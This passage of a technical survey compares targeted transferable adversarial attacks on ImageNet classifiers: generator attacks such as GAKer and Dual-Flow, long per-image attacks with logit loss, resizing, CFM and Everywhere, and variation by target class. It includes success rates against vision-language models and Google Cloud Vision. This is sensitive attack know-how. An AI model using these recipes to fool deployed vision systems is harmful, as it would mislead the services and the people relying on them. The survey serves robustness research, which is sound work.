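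If text relieved the shortage of capacity, CGNC's lead over C-GSP should grow with the number of classes. In Fang and colleagues' results with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the lead was 17.9 points with eight classes and 14.7 points with 200. So text seems to raise the success rate at any number of classes without doing much to stop the decline as classes are added. The results with Inception-v3 are more encouraging, because CGNC's success rate declined more smoothly than C-GSP's. Five CGNC generators for 200 classes each did about as well as 20 C-GSP generators for 50 classes each.

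### Easy samples of the target class

CGNC changes the information the generator receives about the target class. The Easy Sample Matching Attack (ESMA) instead changes where the generator is trained to move images. Gao, Qi and colleagues argue in *Perturbation Towards Easy Samples Improves Targeted Adversarial Transferability* (2023) that an attack should push images towards the region where most examples of the target class lie. Networks trained on the same data tend to agree in this region because it contains many of their training examples, so if an image reaches it on the surrogate, the victim should also assign the image to the target class.

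They support this with a bound on how much two networks' average outputs can differ around a training example. The bound tightens as the number of nearby examples of the same class grows, but loosens as the number of dimensions grows, which is a problem for images with 150,528 values. Their illustration has only two dimensions. They trained three networks on 200 points from two overlapping clusters, and the networks agreed most where the points were dense.

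Measuring density directly is impractical for images, so easy samples serve as a substitute. A sample is easy if a classifier stopped early in training has a low loss on it and that loss changes little when the pixels change. The reasoning is that training reduces the loss fastest in dense regions, because more examples there pull the network in the same direction.

Gao and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by replacing the cross-entropy loss in three per-image attacks with the squared distance to an anchor, the average output for the easy samples of the target class. This raised the success rate over cross-entropy in all 18 comparisons, but by less than one percentage point each time. The improvement over anchors based on randomly selected samples was larger, at 1 to 3 points.

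The full attack, ESMA, trains one generator in two stages. The generator first learns a vector for each target class, placing the vectors close together for classes to which the surrogate gives similar outputs. It then learns to move source images towards the easy samples of whichever target class it is given. *Investigating Deep Watermark Security* (2024) uses ESMA with ten target classes and reports an average improvement of 4% to 8% over other attacks on ordinary victim models.

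Sun and colleagues tested it on a larger scale. They trained one generator per attack for C-GSP, ESMA and their own GAKer, each covering the same 200 ImageNet classes. The table gives averages over seven victim models, excluding the surrogate.

| Surrogate | C-GSP | ESMA | GAKer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 35.6% | 56.5% | 53.3% |
| VGG-19 | 15.4% | 16.3% | 16.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 29.8% | 24.5% | 44.9% |

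The choice of surrogate mattered at least as much as the choice of attack. ESMA was the best of the three with ResNet-50 and the worst with DenseNet-121, where it reached only 81.5% even on its own surrogate. C-GSP was at a disadvantage because Yang and colleagues had recommended far fewer classes per generator. Even so, 35.6% with 200 classes is respectable for an attack that receives only a label.

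### Targets the generator has never seen

All the attacks so far can target only the classes they were trained for. A new class needs a new label or description, which the generator was not trained to use. GAKer (Generalized Adversarial Attacker) avoids this problem by taking a photograph of the target instead of a label.

1. Pass the target photograph through a frozen feature extractor, which is the surrogate without its final classification layer.
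2. Adjust the resulting features with a few small layers and insert them into every block of the generator.
3. Give the generator the source image and clip its output to the budget.
4. Pass the attacked image through the same feature extractor, and do the same with the perturbation on its own.
5. Update the generator so that both sets of features point in the same direction as those of the target photograph.

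With $F$ for the feature extractor, $x_t$ for the target photograph and $D$ for the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity), the loss is

$$D\big(F(x'),\,F(x_t)\big) + 0.5\,D\big(F(\delta),\,F(x_t)\big)$$

This loss doesn't include a class label, so the generator learns the general task of giving one image the features of another. The second term encourages the perturbation to carry the target's features by itself, whatever the source image contains.

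Sun and colleagues trained GAKer on 200 known classes and tested it on the other 800. For each known class, they used the 325 training images with the lowest classification loss, because blurred or partly hidden objects made the attack less effective. For each unknown class, they drew a photograph at random from ten clear ones. The results below use ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Victim | Known classes | Unknown classes |
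|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (white-box) | 96.6% | 41.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 83.4% | 23.1% |
| VGG-19 | 82.2% | 26.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 82.0% | 23.8% |
| Inception-v3 | 34.3% | 5.9% |
| DeiT | 50.3% | 5.0% |
| CLIP | 20.1% | 4.4% |
| ViT | 20.8% | 1.4% |

C-GSP's success rate never exceeded 0.15% on the unknown classes, so GAKer has learned something that carries over to new targets. But its success rate still drops sharply on these classes, especially against the victims that differ most from the surrogate. The paper's text gives 41.69% as the rate on VGG-19 for unknown classes, but according to its table, that is the white-box result and the VGG-19 rate was 26.02%.

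"Unknown" also means only that the generator was not trained with these 800 classes as targets. The feature extractor still comes from a network trained to recognise all 1,000 classes. An attacker would probably do worse if the surrogate had not been trained on the target class.

Training a generator on more classes improves its attacks on unknown classes, up to a point. GAKer did poorly on unknown targets when trained on 10 or 50 known classes. With 500, its white-box success rate on unknown classes reached 49.5%, but Sun and colleagues considered the gain over 200 classes too small to justify the extra training. These results are some of the best ImageNet evidence that classes share structure a generator can reuse, since the generator could only have learned about the unknown classes from the known ones.

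Wang and colleagues' 2026 review finds that neither labels nor features alone are enough to ensure targeted transfer, and that generators now commonly combine several kinds of information. GAKer trains on features alone, yet on known classes it beat C-GSP with all three surrogates and came close to ESMA or surpassed it.

Sun and colleagues also tried unknown targets on Qwen-VL and LLaVA, two models that answer questions about images. They asked each model whether the image contained the target class and counted "yes" as a success. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, GAKer succeeded 52.6% of the time on Qwen-VL and 56.5% on LLaVA, about twice its rate on the easiest classifiers. But this test is much looser than requiring the target as the top-1 label. The models answered "yes" for 7% or 8% of unaltered images, and C-GSP, which had failed almost completely on classifiers, scored 12.5% and 13.9%.

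### A larger, pretrained generator

The most direct way to address a shortage of capacity is to use a bigger network. In *Dual-Flow*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) attribute the weak transfer of earlier general attackers to limited capacity, and build theirs on Stable Diffusion, a large public model that creates images from text. This kind of diffusion model turns noise into an image in many small steps. At each step, the network outputs a velocity, which gives the direction in which to change the image.

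Dual-Flow uses two copies of this network. The first moves the source image part of the way towards noise, and the second turns the result into an adversarial image.

1. Run the original model in reverse for six steps, which takes the source image a quarter of the way to noise.
2. Give the second copy a text description of the target class, in the same form as CGNC's.
3. Run the second copy for six steps back towards a clean image.
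4. Clip the result to the perturbation budget.

Only the second copy needs training, and only through a small set of added weights. At each of its six steps, training estimates where the image would end up if it continued in a straight line:

$$\hat{x}_0 = x_\tau - \tau\, v(x_\tau, \tau, t)$$

Here $\tau$ is the current distance towards noise, $x_\tau$ the current image, $v$ the velocity and $t$ the target class. The method clips this estimate, feeds it to the surrogate and updates the weights to lower the cross-entropy for the target class. The second copy is therefore trained on the same kind of intermediate images that it processes during an attack, and attacking a new image requires no gradients.

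With eight target classes and Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Dual-Flow averaged 74.0% on six victims, compared with 52.8% for CGNC. With ResNet-152, the averages were 70.8% and 58.4%. Dual-Flow did worse than CGNC on the surrogates (90.1% against 96.0% on Inception-v3), so its advantage comes from transferring better.

The perturbations also contain more features of the target class. When Chen and colleagues rescaled the Inception-v3 perturbations and fed them to the victim models without the photographs, the models classified them as the target class 72.0% of the time on average, compared with 13.8% for CGNC. A model that can already generate images of a class presumably has less to learn about making other images look like that class.

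Size alone doesn't explain the improvement. Chen and colleagues trained the same model in several other ways, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, and all of them did worse than the much smaller CGNC. Variants that added random noise instead of following the fixed path averaged between 14.9% and 46.0%, and a variant that penalised departures from the original model's path reached 56.1%.

The gain from fine-tuning on a single class better shows how much a generator loses by sharing. Fine-tuning raised CGNC's score by 17.2 points with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 10.4 points with ResNet-152, but raised Dual-Flow's by only 2.8 and 2.4 points. (The paper gives a higher average for the fine-tuned ResNet-152 version, 76.1%, but that figure includes the surrogate, and the six victims average 73.2%.) Fine-tuning also adds training, so these gains probably overstate the loss from sharing. For Dual-Flow,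 that loss seems to be small with eight classes.

We don't know whether it would stay small with 1,000 target classes. Dual-Flow trained for 50,000 steps with eight images per step, or about 50,000 images for each of its eight target classes. The same amount of training spread over all 1,000 ImageNet classes would leave 400 images per class.

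## The case for optimising each image without a trained attacker

Zhao and colleagues argue that targeted transfer looked nearly impossible without a trained attacker mainly because researchers stopped per-image attacks after about 20 steps. That is enough for untargeted attacks, which converge quickly, but targeted attacks need more.

Zhao and colleagues ran the iterative gradient-sign attack for 300 steps and replaced the cross-entropy loss with the plain logit of the target class.

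### Why cross-entropy stalls

Writing out the softmax in the cross-entropy loss gives

$$J_{CE} = -z_t + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial J_{CE}}{\partial z_t} = -1 + \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_t - 1$$

As the target's probability approaches one, this gradient approaches zero. The logit loss drops the second term of the cross-entropy, so its gradient is constant:

$$J_{logit} = -z_t, \qquad \frac{\partial J_{logit}}{\partial z_t} = -1$$

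Suppose all 999 other classes have a logit of zero. As the target logit rises, the two gradients compare as follows.

| Target logit | Target probability | Cross-entropy gradient | Logit-loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 11.5 | 0.99 | −0.01 | −1 |
| 16.1 | 0.9999 | −0.0001 | −1 |

In all three rows the surrogate already outputs the target class, so a white-box attacker could stop. A transfer attacker should continue, because the victim's class boundaries are different and a larger lead for the target class on the surrogate allows for more difference between the two models. But cross-entropy provides very little gradient at this stage.

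A small gradient shouldn't slow the attack by itself, however, since the attack keeps only the sign of each entry. The full gradient with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla J_{CE} = (1-p_t)\left(\sum_{i\neq t}\frac{p_i}{1-p_t}\,\nabla z_i - \nabla z_t\right)$$

and taking signs removes the factor $1-p_t$, unless it is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The direction in brackets also matters. It raises the target logit and lowers the logits of the other classes, mainly those with the most remaining probability. Cross-entropy can therefore improve even if the target logit doesn't rise.

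This fits what Weng, Luo and colleagues observed in *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) on 50 images attacked through ResNet-50. With cross-entropy, the highest logits rose quickly in the first few steps. After that, the target's lead over the other classes stopped growing and the logits fell together. With the logit loss, both the target logit and its lead kept growing.

### What more steps change

Zhao and colleagues compared these losses and an older one, Po+Trip, on the 1,000 NIPS contest images. Po+Trip is designed to make the gradient grow during the attack instead of shrinking, and it also pushes the image away from its correct class. The table gives targeted success rates for attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121.

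| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| Po+Trip | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
| Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |

After 20 steps, the three losses are within three points of one another, so a researcher who stopped there would conclude that the choice of loss hardly matters. After 300 steps, the logit loss is 30 points ahead of cross-entropy. Weng and colleagues repeated the 300-step test five times and got almost the same averages, 71.8% for the logit loss and 42.7% for cross-entropy.

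Stopping early can reverse a ranking. In another test, Zhao and colleagues used six networks from the Inception and ResNet families, preparing each attack jointly on five and testing it on the sixth. After 20 steps, Po+Trip averaged 56.8% and cross-entropy 51.6%. After 100 steps, cross-entropy led by 87.7% to 84.4%. They suspect that Po+Trip's growing gradient makes the attack overshoot, although a larger gradient alone shouldn't lengthen a step that uses only the gradient's signs.

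The logit loss averaged 88.1% in the same test, barely above cross-entropy. Each victim was closely related to some of the surrogates, so the test was probably too easy to separate the two losses. The logit loss did much better than cross-entropy when Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with four networks of unrelated design.

More steps don't solve every transfer problem. From Inception-v3 to DenseNet-121, the logit loss reached a success rate of only 5.3% after 300 steps. Extra steps also eventually stop helping. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested targeted attacks on six commercial models that take both images and text, using 100 image pairs for each model. The average success rate rose from 69.5% at 100 steps to 85.5% at 300, but was 82.5% at 400 and 84.5% at 500. These models aren't ImageNet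 classifiers, so the rates aren't comparable with those above, but 300 steps was a reasonable stopping point for them too.

### Random resizing

The long attacks also depend on input diversity, a technique that Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) developed for untargeted attacks in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*. They reasoned that an attack can overfit to its surrogate much as a network overfits to its training images, so they borrowed the usual remedy of randomly altering the input.

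1. With a probability of 0.5, enlarge the current image from 299 by 299 pixels to a random size of up to 329 by 329. Otherwise, leave it unchanged and skip to step 3.
2. Pad the enlarged image with zeros to 330 by 330 pixels, placing it at a random position.
3. Feed the result to the surrogate, trace the gradient back to the original pixels and take the usual step.

Resizing and padding the image during the attack means the perturbation must work at slightly different sizes and positions. Xie and colleagues also tried rotating and flipping the image, but perturbations made with resizing and padding transferred best. In untargeted attacks from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, this method raised the success rate from 14.8% to 35.5%. Adding momentum, which combines the current gradient with those from earlier steps, raised it to 63.9%.

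Zhao and colleagues combine resizing, momentum and a slight blur of the gradient, which approximates averaging the gradient over shifted copies of the image. Resizing alone gave substantial targeted transfer, but momentum or blurring alone made little difference. Earlier attempts at targeted transfer were held back by using only momentum, as well as by stopping too soon.

How the image is resized also affects the success rate. *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Byun, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) compared the original method, applied with probability 0.7, with a newer version that resizes at every step and then shrinks the padded image back to its original size. With the logit loss, 300 steps and ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the newer version raised the average success rate on nine convolutional victims from 30.9% to 44.0%.

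Resizing can also make an attack worse. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, ran 10-step untargeted attacks against four victims. Resizing raised the average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% when the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% when the surrogate was an adversarially trained one. They tentatively suggest that resizing distorts the gradient in both cases but also averages out some of its noise, and that this doesn't make up for the distortion in adversarially trained networks because they have little noise to remove.

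It's unclear whether this warning extends to long targeted attacks. Byun and colleagues also used a ResNet-50 with very light adversarial training as the surrogate. Switching to the more aggressive resizing raised their average on five transformer victims from 18.5% to 29.1%.

### Widening the logit margin

The logit loss ignores the other classes, and Weng and colleagues found that the logits of those classes also rise considerably during a long attack. The attack may transfer better if it increases the margin between the target's logit and the others. Weng and colleagues therefore return to cross-entropy but divide every logit by a constant $T$, called the temperature, before the softmax. In the example above, a target logit of 11.5 gives a probability of 99% at $T = 1$ but only 1% at $T = 5$. At $T = 5$, the target needs a logit of about 57.5 to reach 99%, so the attack keeps widening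 the margin for much longer.

The table gives success rates on DenseNet-121 after 300 steps.

| Loss | From ResNet-50 | From VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, $T = 1$ | 42.7% | 0.3% |
| Cross-entropy, $T = 2$ | 67.7% | 1.6% |
| Cross-entropy, $T = 5$ | 77.8% | 7.8% |
| Cross-entropy, $T = 10$ | 77.0% | 11.7% |
| Cross-entropy, $T = 20$ | 74.3% | 13.8% |
| Logit loss | 71.8% | 13.9% |

At high temperatures, cross-entropy behaves much like the logit loss. Every class has a probability near 1/1,000, so the loss penalises all the non-target classes almost equally. In a typical classifier, their contributions to the gradient nearly cancel because the class weight vectors sum to roughly zero. This leaves the logit-loss gradient divided by $T$, and taking signs removes the division. With ResNet-50, a moderate temperature works better than either extreme, perhaps because it gives some extra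 weight to the highest-scoring other classes without letting them dominate the gradient.

The best temperature depends on the surrogate, so Weng and colleagues also tried dividing all logits by the current gap between the two highest. This fixes the top gap at 1 and keeps the target's probability below about 73%, however long the attack runs. Without tuning, this method reached a success rate of 76.5% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 14.5% with VGG-16.

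Another variant aligns the image's features with the target class's weight vector. Combined with $T = 5$, it reached 82.4% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate but only 2.3% with VGG-16. An attacker who tunes the loss on one surrogate can't assume it will work on another.

The same change also improves trained attackers. Weng and colleagues trained class-specific generators with TTP's setup but replaced its matching losses with cross-entropy. Across four victim models, these generators averaged 76.0% at $T = 1$ and 90.2% at $T = 5$, compared with 79.7% for TTP. Better losses therefore strengthen the case for per-image attacks only when the comparison is with generators that don't use those losses.

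### Clean feature mixup

Clean feature mixup (CFM), by Byun and colleagues, makes the surrogate harder to attack while the attacker optimises the image. The idea is that a perturbation may otherwise succeed on the surrogate by exploiting only a few of its features, which the victim may not respond to. CFM mixes features from unaltered images into the surrogate's deeper layers, so that the perturbation has to use more varied features to reach the target class.

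1. Pass a batch of unaltered images through the surrogate and store their features at the deeper convolutional layers and the final fully connected layers.
2. At each attack step, select each of these layers with a probability of 0.1.
3. In a selected layer, shuffle the stored features between the images of the batch and mix them into the current features:

$$f'_i = (1-\alpha_i)\,f_i + \alpha_i\,f^{\,clean}_{s_i}$$

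Here $f_i$ is the current feature map of attacked image $i$, and $s_i$ is the image whose stored features it receives. The weight $\alpha_i$ takes a random value between 0 and 0.75 for each channel. An image's own unaltered features pull the prediction back towards its correct class, while features from another image pull it towards that image's class.

Both kinds of interference helped. With the lightly adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate, CFM averaged 61.9% on ten difficult victims. It averaged 55.7% without shuffling, when each image was mixed only with its own features. Admix, an earlier method that blends other images into the pixels instead of the features, averaged 37.0%.

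The next table compares CFM with other additions to the attack, all using the logit loss, 300 steps and an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The averages exclude the surrogate, and the times are for one Titan Xp graphics card.

| Addition to the attack | Average on nine victims | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Original random resizing | 30.9% | 3.7 |
| Newer resizing | 44.0% | 3.3 |
| Newer resizing, Admix | 53.5% | 9.7 |
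| Newer resizing, gradients at nearby points | 53.9% | 19.8 |
| Newer resizing, dimmed copies of the image | 58.8% | 16.2 |
| Rendering on 3D objects (ODI) | 66.0% | 9.1 |
| Newer resizing, CFM | 72.0% | 3.7 |

CFM has the highest success rate and is one of the fastest, because storing the features takes only one extra forward pass. But it needs other images in the batch, so Zeng and colleagues don't strictly count it as a simple per-image attack. The other images don't have to show the target class, so an attacker can easily obtain them.

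Weng, Luo and Li (*Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration*, 2024) refined both the mixing and the loss. They removed the strongest component of the stored features before mixing, because it contributes most to the surrogate's own prediction. This raised the average on the same nine victims from 72.0% to 72.9%. They then replaced the logit loss with cross-entropy on logits divided by a number that depends on the target's lead and the spread of all the logits. This raised the average to 78.5%, so most of the improvement came from the loss. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the new loss made almost no difference.

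### The Everywhere attack

The Everywhere attack by Zeng and colleagues spreads evidence for the target class throughout the image and can be added to most other per-image attacks.

1. Randomly resize the current image and divide it into a 4 by 4 grid of blocks.
2. Choose nine blocks at random. For each one, make an image that contains only that block and fill the rest with the dataset's average colour.
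3. Feed these nine images and the whole image to the surrogate, with the same target class for all ten.
4. Compute the gradient of the combined loss, then apply blurring, momentum and the usual clipped step.

The effect is visible in universal perturbations optimised for the class "chickadee". The logit attack alone produced one large bird, while adding Everywhere produced at least four smaller ones.

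With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 200 steps, Everywhere raised the average success rate on four victims from 38.6% to 49.7% for the logit attack, and from 60.9% to 69.8% for CFM. The number of steps was the same with and without Everywhere, but each Everywhere step processes ten images instead of one, so some of the gain could come from the extra computation. Running the logit attack longer probably wouldn't match this gain, since most of its improvement comes in the first 100 steps.

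Zeng and colleagues also attacked 100 images on Google Cloud Vision, using an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the same list rule as Zhao and colleagues. CFM alone succeeded on 26% of images, and CFM with Everywhere succeeded on 47%. The logit attack succeeded on 18% in the earlier test, but the service may have changed between the tests.

Wang and colleagues describe Everywhere as the state of the art in their 2026 benchmark, but another per-image attack, L2T, scored much higher in their results. Averaged over the seven undefended victims, L2T scored 77.6%, Everywhere 54.0%, CFM 47.6% and the logit attack 14.6%. L2T is an input-transformation method designed for untargeted attacks. The logit attack's low score is partly due to weak optimisation, since it reached the target class on only 57.2% of images even on its own surrogate.

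### Class patterns without training

Naseer and colleagues argued that an attacker learns what a class looks like by training on many photographs. Zhao and colleagues tested whether optimisation can find a class's patterns without any photographs. For each ImageNet class, they started from a plain grey image, ran the logit attack towards that class for 300 steps and added the resulting perturbation to all 1,000 contest images.

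When tested on the classifier used to make them, the perturbations had an average success rate of 65.9% for VGG-16, 22.8% for ResNet-50, 21.8% for DenseNet-121 and 4.7% for Inception-v3. Cross-entropy did worse on all four, with 20.1% on VGG-16 and 9.2% on ResNet-50. So for some classifiers, gradients from a single classifier can produce a pattern that works on many images. Training on photographs still seems to help on others, since GAP's universal perturbations reached 52.0% on Inception-v3 with a smaller cap of 10, although only for ten target classes.

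Zhao and colleagues also compared per-image attacks with the Feature Distribution Attack, which requires small extra classifiers trained for each target class. They started from random noise and removed the perturbation cap. With the same number of steps, the logit attack transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 84.1% of the time, and even the cross-entropy attack, at 69.3%, did better than the Feature Distribution Attack, at 65.8%.

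### The cost of each image

The main objection to per-image attacks is that the attacker has to repeat the optimisation for every image. At about three seconds per image, the 300-step logit attack would need about 35 days on one graphics processor to attack a million images. Everywhere requires 2,000 forward and 2,000 backward passes through the surrogate for 200 steps. Zeng and colleagues concede that generators, once trained, are much more efficient. A delay of several seconds per frame would also be a problem for an attacker who has to alter live video.

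Zhao and colleagues reply that a real attacker is not limited to 20 steps. They consider it unrealistic to limit an attack to fewer than several thousand iterations, and point out that other researchers have broken several defences by running attacks longer. Someone who wants to alter one important image can easily wait three seconds, or even an hour. This is a good argument against stopping early when measuring how vulnerable a classifier is, but it doesn't apply to an attacker with a million images to process.

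The number of steps is also a poor measure of how much computation an attack needs. In Byun and colleagues' comparison, all the attacks ran for 300 steps, but the slowest took six times as long per image as the fastest. Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much computation their attacks use, because many recent methods improve transfer by computing gradients on several copies of an image at each step.

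## How success varies with the target class and the source image

Most published success rates for trained attackers are averages over eight or ten target classes out of ImageNet's 1,000. Such an average represents the other classes only if the success rate varies little between targets or the chosen targets are typical. Naseer and colleagues published the individual results behind one of their ten-target averages, and the success rate varied greatly between targets.

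### Ten targets

The table gives targeted success rates for TTP, a set of class-specific generators. The victim is an ordinary VGG-16 in the first three columns and one trained on stylised images in the last. The second column shows the standard attack with one surrogate.

| Target class | ResNet-50, no augmented copies | ResNet-50 | Four ResNets | ResNet-50, stylised victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
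| Grey owl | 56.5% | 56.7% | 85.1% | 1.3% |
| French bulldog | 49.0% | 63.7% | 63.3% | 11.6% |
| Snowmobile | 41.3% | 70.4% | 89.6% | 35.4% |
| Model T | 56.5% | 76.5% | 90.7% | 20.5% |
| Cannon | 61.9% | 79.5% | 90.5% | 17.0% |
| Street sign | 72.9% | 80.8% | 90.4% | 30.9% |
| Goose | 80.9% | 84.1% | 94.5% | 69.6% |
| Parachute | 89.4% | 89.8% | 96.1% | 33.2% |
| Fire truck | 82.9% | 91.5% | 95.8% | 15.2% |
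| Hippopotamus | 43.9% | 94.9% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

The rates in the second column average 78.8%, with a standard deviation of 12.3 points. If the ten targets were a random sample of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the standard error of this average would be $12.3/\sqrt{10} \approx 3.9$ points. With ten values, a 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors either way, or about 9 points, so the attack's average over all 1,000 classes could be anywhere from 70% to 88%. On the stylised victim, the average is only 30.3%, with a standard deviation of 23 points and a 95% margin of 16 points.

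The order of difficulty also changes with the attack. Hippopotamus was the second hardest target without augmented copies of the source images and the easiest with them. Grey owl gained almost nothing from the copies but 28 points from three additional surrogates. Calling a class hard therefore makes little sense without naming the attack and the networks. Some of the variation may also be due to chance in training, since the paper gives only one rate for each class and setting.

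### From ten targets to a hundred

Naseer and colleagues repeated their test with a hundred targets, again using one generator per class and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Each cell below gives the ten-target average, then the hundred-target average.

| Victim | GAP | CDA | TTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 58.5% → 47.9% | 64.6% → 53.4% | 78.2% → 69.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 71.7% → 58.1% | 73.6% → 60.3% | 81.6% → 77.5% |
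| ResNet-152 | 64.9% → 54.7% | 70.3% → 57.7% | 80.6% → 75.7% |
| WideResNet-50 | 61.8% → 49.7% | 69.3% → 51.2% | 78.3% → 74.6% |

TTP's largest drop, 8.6 points on VGG-19, is just within the 9-point margin, so sampling variation could explain it. GAP and CDA lost more, between 10 and 18 points, so the choice of targets also affects comparisons between attacks. For example, TTP led CDA on WideResNet-50 by 9 points with ten targets and by 23 with a hundred.

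The hundred targets are probably not a random sample either. The paper describes a random draw, but the published list contains all ten of the earlier targets. Each class had a one in ten chance of being drawn, so this is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The ten may have been kept and the other 90 drawn at random. Those 90 had an average success rate of about 68.6% on VGG-19, almost 10 points below the original ten.

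A change in the mix of classes doesn't explain the drop, because animals make up 40% of both the ten targets and the hundred, and dog breeds make up 10% and 12%. The new targets must have been harder for some other reason. With DenseNet-121 as the victim, the success rates for six of them are 49.6% for rapeseed, 67.3% for sewing machine, 74.5% for anemone fish, 77.1% for buckle, 89.1% for sea urchin and 95.2% for lipstick.

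### All 1,000 targets

Zhao and colleagues tested the universal perturbations described earlier with every class as the target, so their averages have no uncertainty from the choice of targets. But they report only the average for each network, so readers can't tell whether a few hundred classes almost never work. Han and colleagues also drew targets from all 1,000 classes for their general attacker and reported one rate per network.

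Success rates by class from either test would show how misleading a sample of ten can be. Publishing them would take almost no extra work, because the researchers have already run the attacks.

### The target's rank for the source image

A classifier can rank the same target class high for one photograph and low for another. To measure how much this affects an attack's success, Zhao and colleagues chose target classes at different ranks in a classifier's prediction for the unaltered image. The correct class normally comes first, so the second-ranked class is the closest alternative. The table gives transfer rates for the three losses they compared.

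| Rank of the target class | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 89.9% | 82.6% | 83.8% |
| 10th | 76.7% | 77.6% | 81.3% |
| 200th | 49.7% | 58.4% | 75.0% |
| 500th | 43.1% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| 800th | 37.0% | 49.1% | 65.1% |
| 1,000th | 25.1% | 38.2% | 52.8% |

The description of the test mentions only the "prediction list of the original image", so it is unclear whether the surrogate or the victim produced the ranking. A real transfer attacker would have only the surrogate's ranking. The description also doesn't name the two networks. They were probably ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim, because the rates at rank 500 are close to those for that pair with the contest's assigned targets (42.6% for cross-entropy and 72.5% for the logit loss).

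Cross-entropy is the best of the three losses at rank 2 and the worst at every other rank in the table. A researcher who tested only second-ranked targets would recommend it, even though it trails the logit loss by 28 points at rank 500, about the average rank of a randomly chosen target. Cross-entropy's advantage at rank 2 may come from lowering the logits of the most probable other classes. When the target is already second, its main competitor is the correct class, and lowering that class's logit may be most of what the attack needs to do.

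Between ranks 2 and 200, the success rate falls by 40 points with cross-entropy but by only 9 with the logit loss. Between ranks 800 and 1,000, it falls by 11 or 12 points with all three losses, so the least likely classes are clearly harder to target even with the best loss.

This experiment is good evidence that target classes resembling the source image are easier to reach. However, a class may rank last either because it looks nothing like this photograph or because the classifier seldom gives it a high score for any photograph. To separate these effects, researchers would have to attack towards the same class from images where it ranks high and from images where it ranks low.

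Results on small images also suggest that the combination of source and target class matters. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) changes a single pixel in each CIFAR-10 image and finds some source-target pairs much more vulnerable than others. A fair number of images could be misclassified as two, three or four other classes, but rarely as all nine.

### Why the second-ranked class isn't always the easiest

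AutoAttack, the standard test of defended classifiers, targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) shows two ImageNet images on which AutoAttack fails, although the same targeted attack succeeds when aimed at a lower-ranked class. The successful target had the 18th highest logit for one image and the 52nd highest for the other.

The paper motivates its choice of targets with linear classifiers, where it is easy to see how this can happen. If $y$ is the correct class and $t$ the target, the smallest cap on each pixel change that lets $t$ overtake $y$ is

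$$\epsilon = \frac{z_y - z_t}{\|\nabla z_y - \nabla z_t\|_1}$$

The numerator is the logit gap. The denominator is the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' gradients, which measures how quickly the gap can close. The logits for two similar dog breeds respond to much the same pixels, so most changes raise or lower both together.

In the earlier example, malamute led husky by 2 and airliner by 13. If the denominator is 1 for husky and 10 for airliner, husky needs a cap of 2 and airliner needs only 1.3. Real classifiers aren't linear, and Zhao and colleagues found that high-ranked classes are easier targets on average. But for a particular image, the class with the smallest logit gap may not be the easiest target.

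### Hard targets with the same source images

With a universal perturbation, target classes can be compared without the influence of the source image, because every class is tested on the same photographs. Hirano and Takemoto (2019), in *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations*, made one for each of three randomly chosen classes. Their method goes through 40,000 images in random order. If the current perturbation doesn't give an image the target label, the method takes one gradient step towards the target class and keeps the step if the image then gets that label. Whenever the perturbation exceeds the size limit, the method shrinks it.

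The table gives white-box success rates on 10,000 other images. The size limit corresponds to a root mean square change of about 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Target class | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 57.6% | 55.2% | 66.5% |
| Stone wall | 46.7% | 48.1% | 74.4% |
| Broccoli | 29.0% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Broccoli was the hardest target on all three networks, and on VGG-16 attacks targeting it succeeded half as often as those targeting golf ball. The source images can't explain this difference. Golf ball was easier than stone wall on the two VGG networks but harder on ResNet-50, so a target's difficulty also depends on the network. Raising the limit by one third increased every success rate and narrowed the gap between golf ball and broccoli on VGG-16 from 29 percentage points to 21.

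Xu and colleagues found an even larger difference with UnivIntruder, which builds its universal perturbations from CLIP and the class names. They tested five ImageNet classes spaced 200 apart in the class list and capped the perturbations at 32. The rates below are averages over seven families of victim models.

| Target class | Ranked first | In the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Hen | 69.7% | 95.5% |
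| Sombrero | 69.1% | 89.9% |
| Jeans | 67.0% | 87.1% |
| Amphibious vehicle | 64.4% | 88.5% |
| Labrador retriever | 23.0% | 63.4% |

The paper's main ImageNet results all use hen, the easiest of the five target classes. The average success rate over the five is 58.6%, 11 points lower than for hen alone. Five targets are too few to estimate how common classes like Labrador retriever are, but they do show that the success rate for one target can't be assumed to hold for others.

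### Crowded neighbourhoods

One explanation for hard targets is the one suggested earlier for dog breeds, that the victim can choose many similar classes instead.

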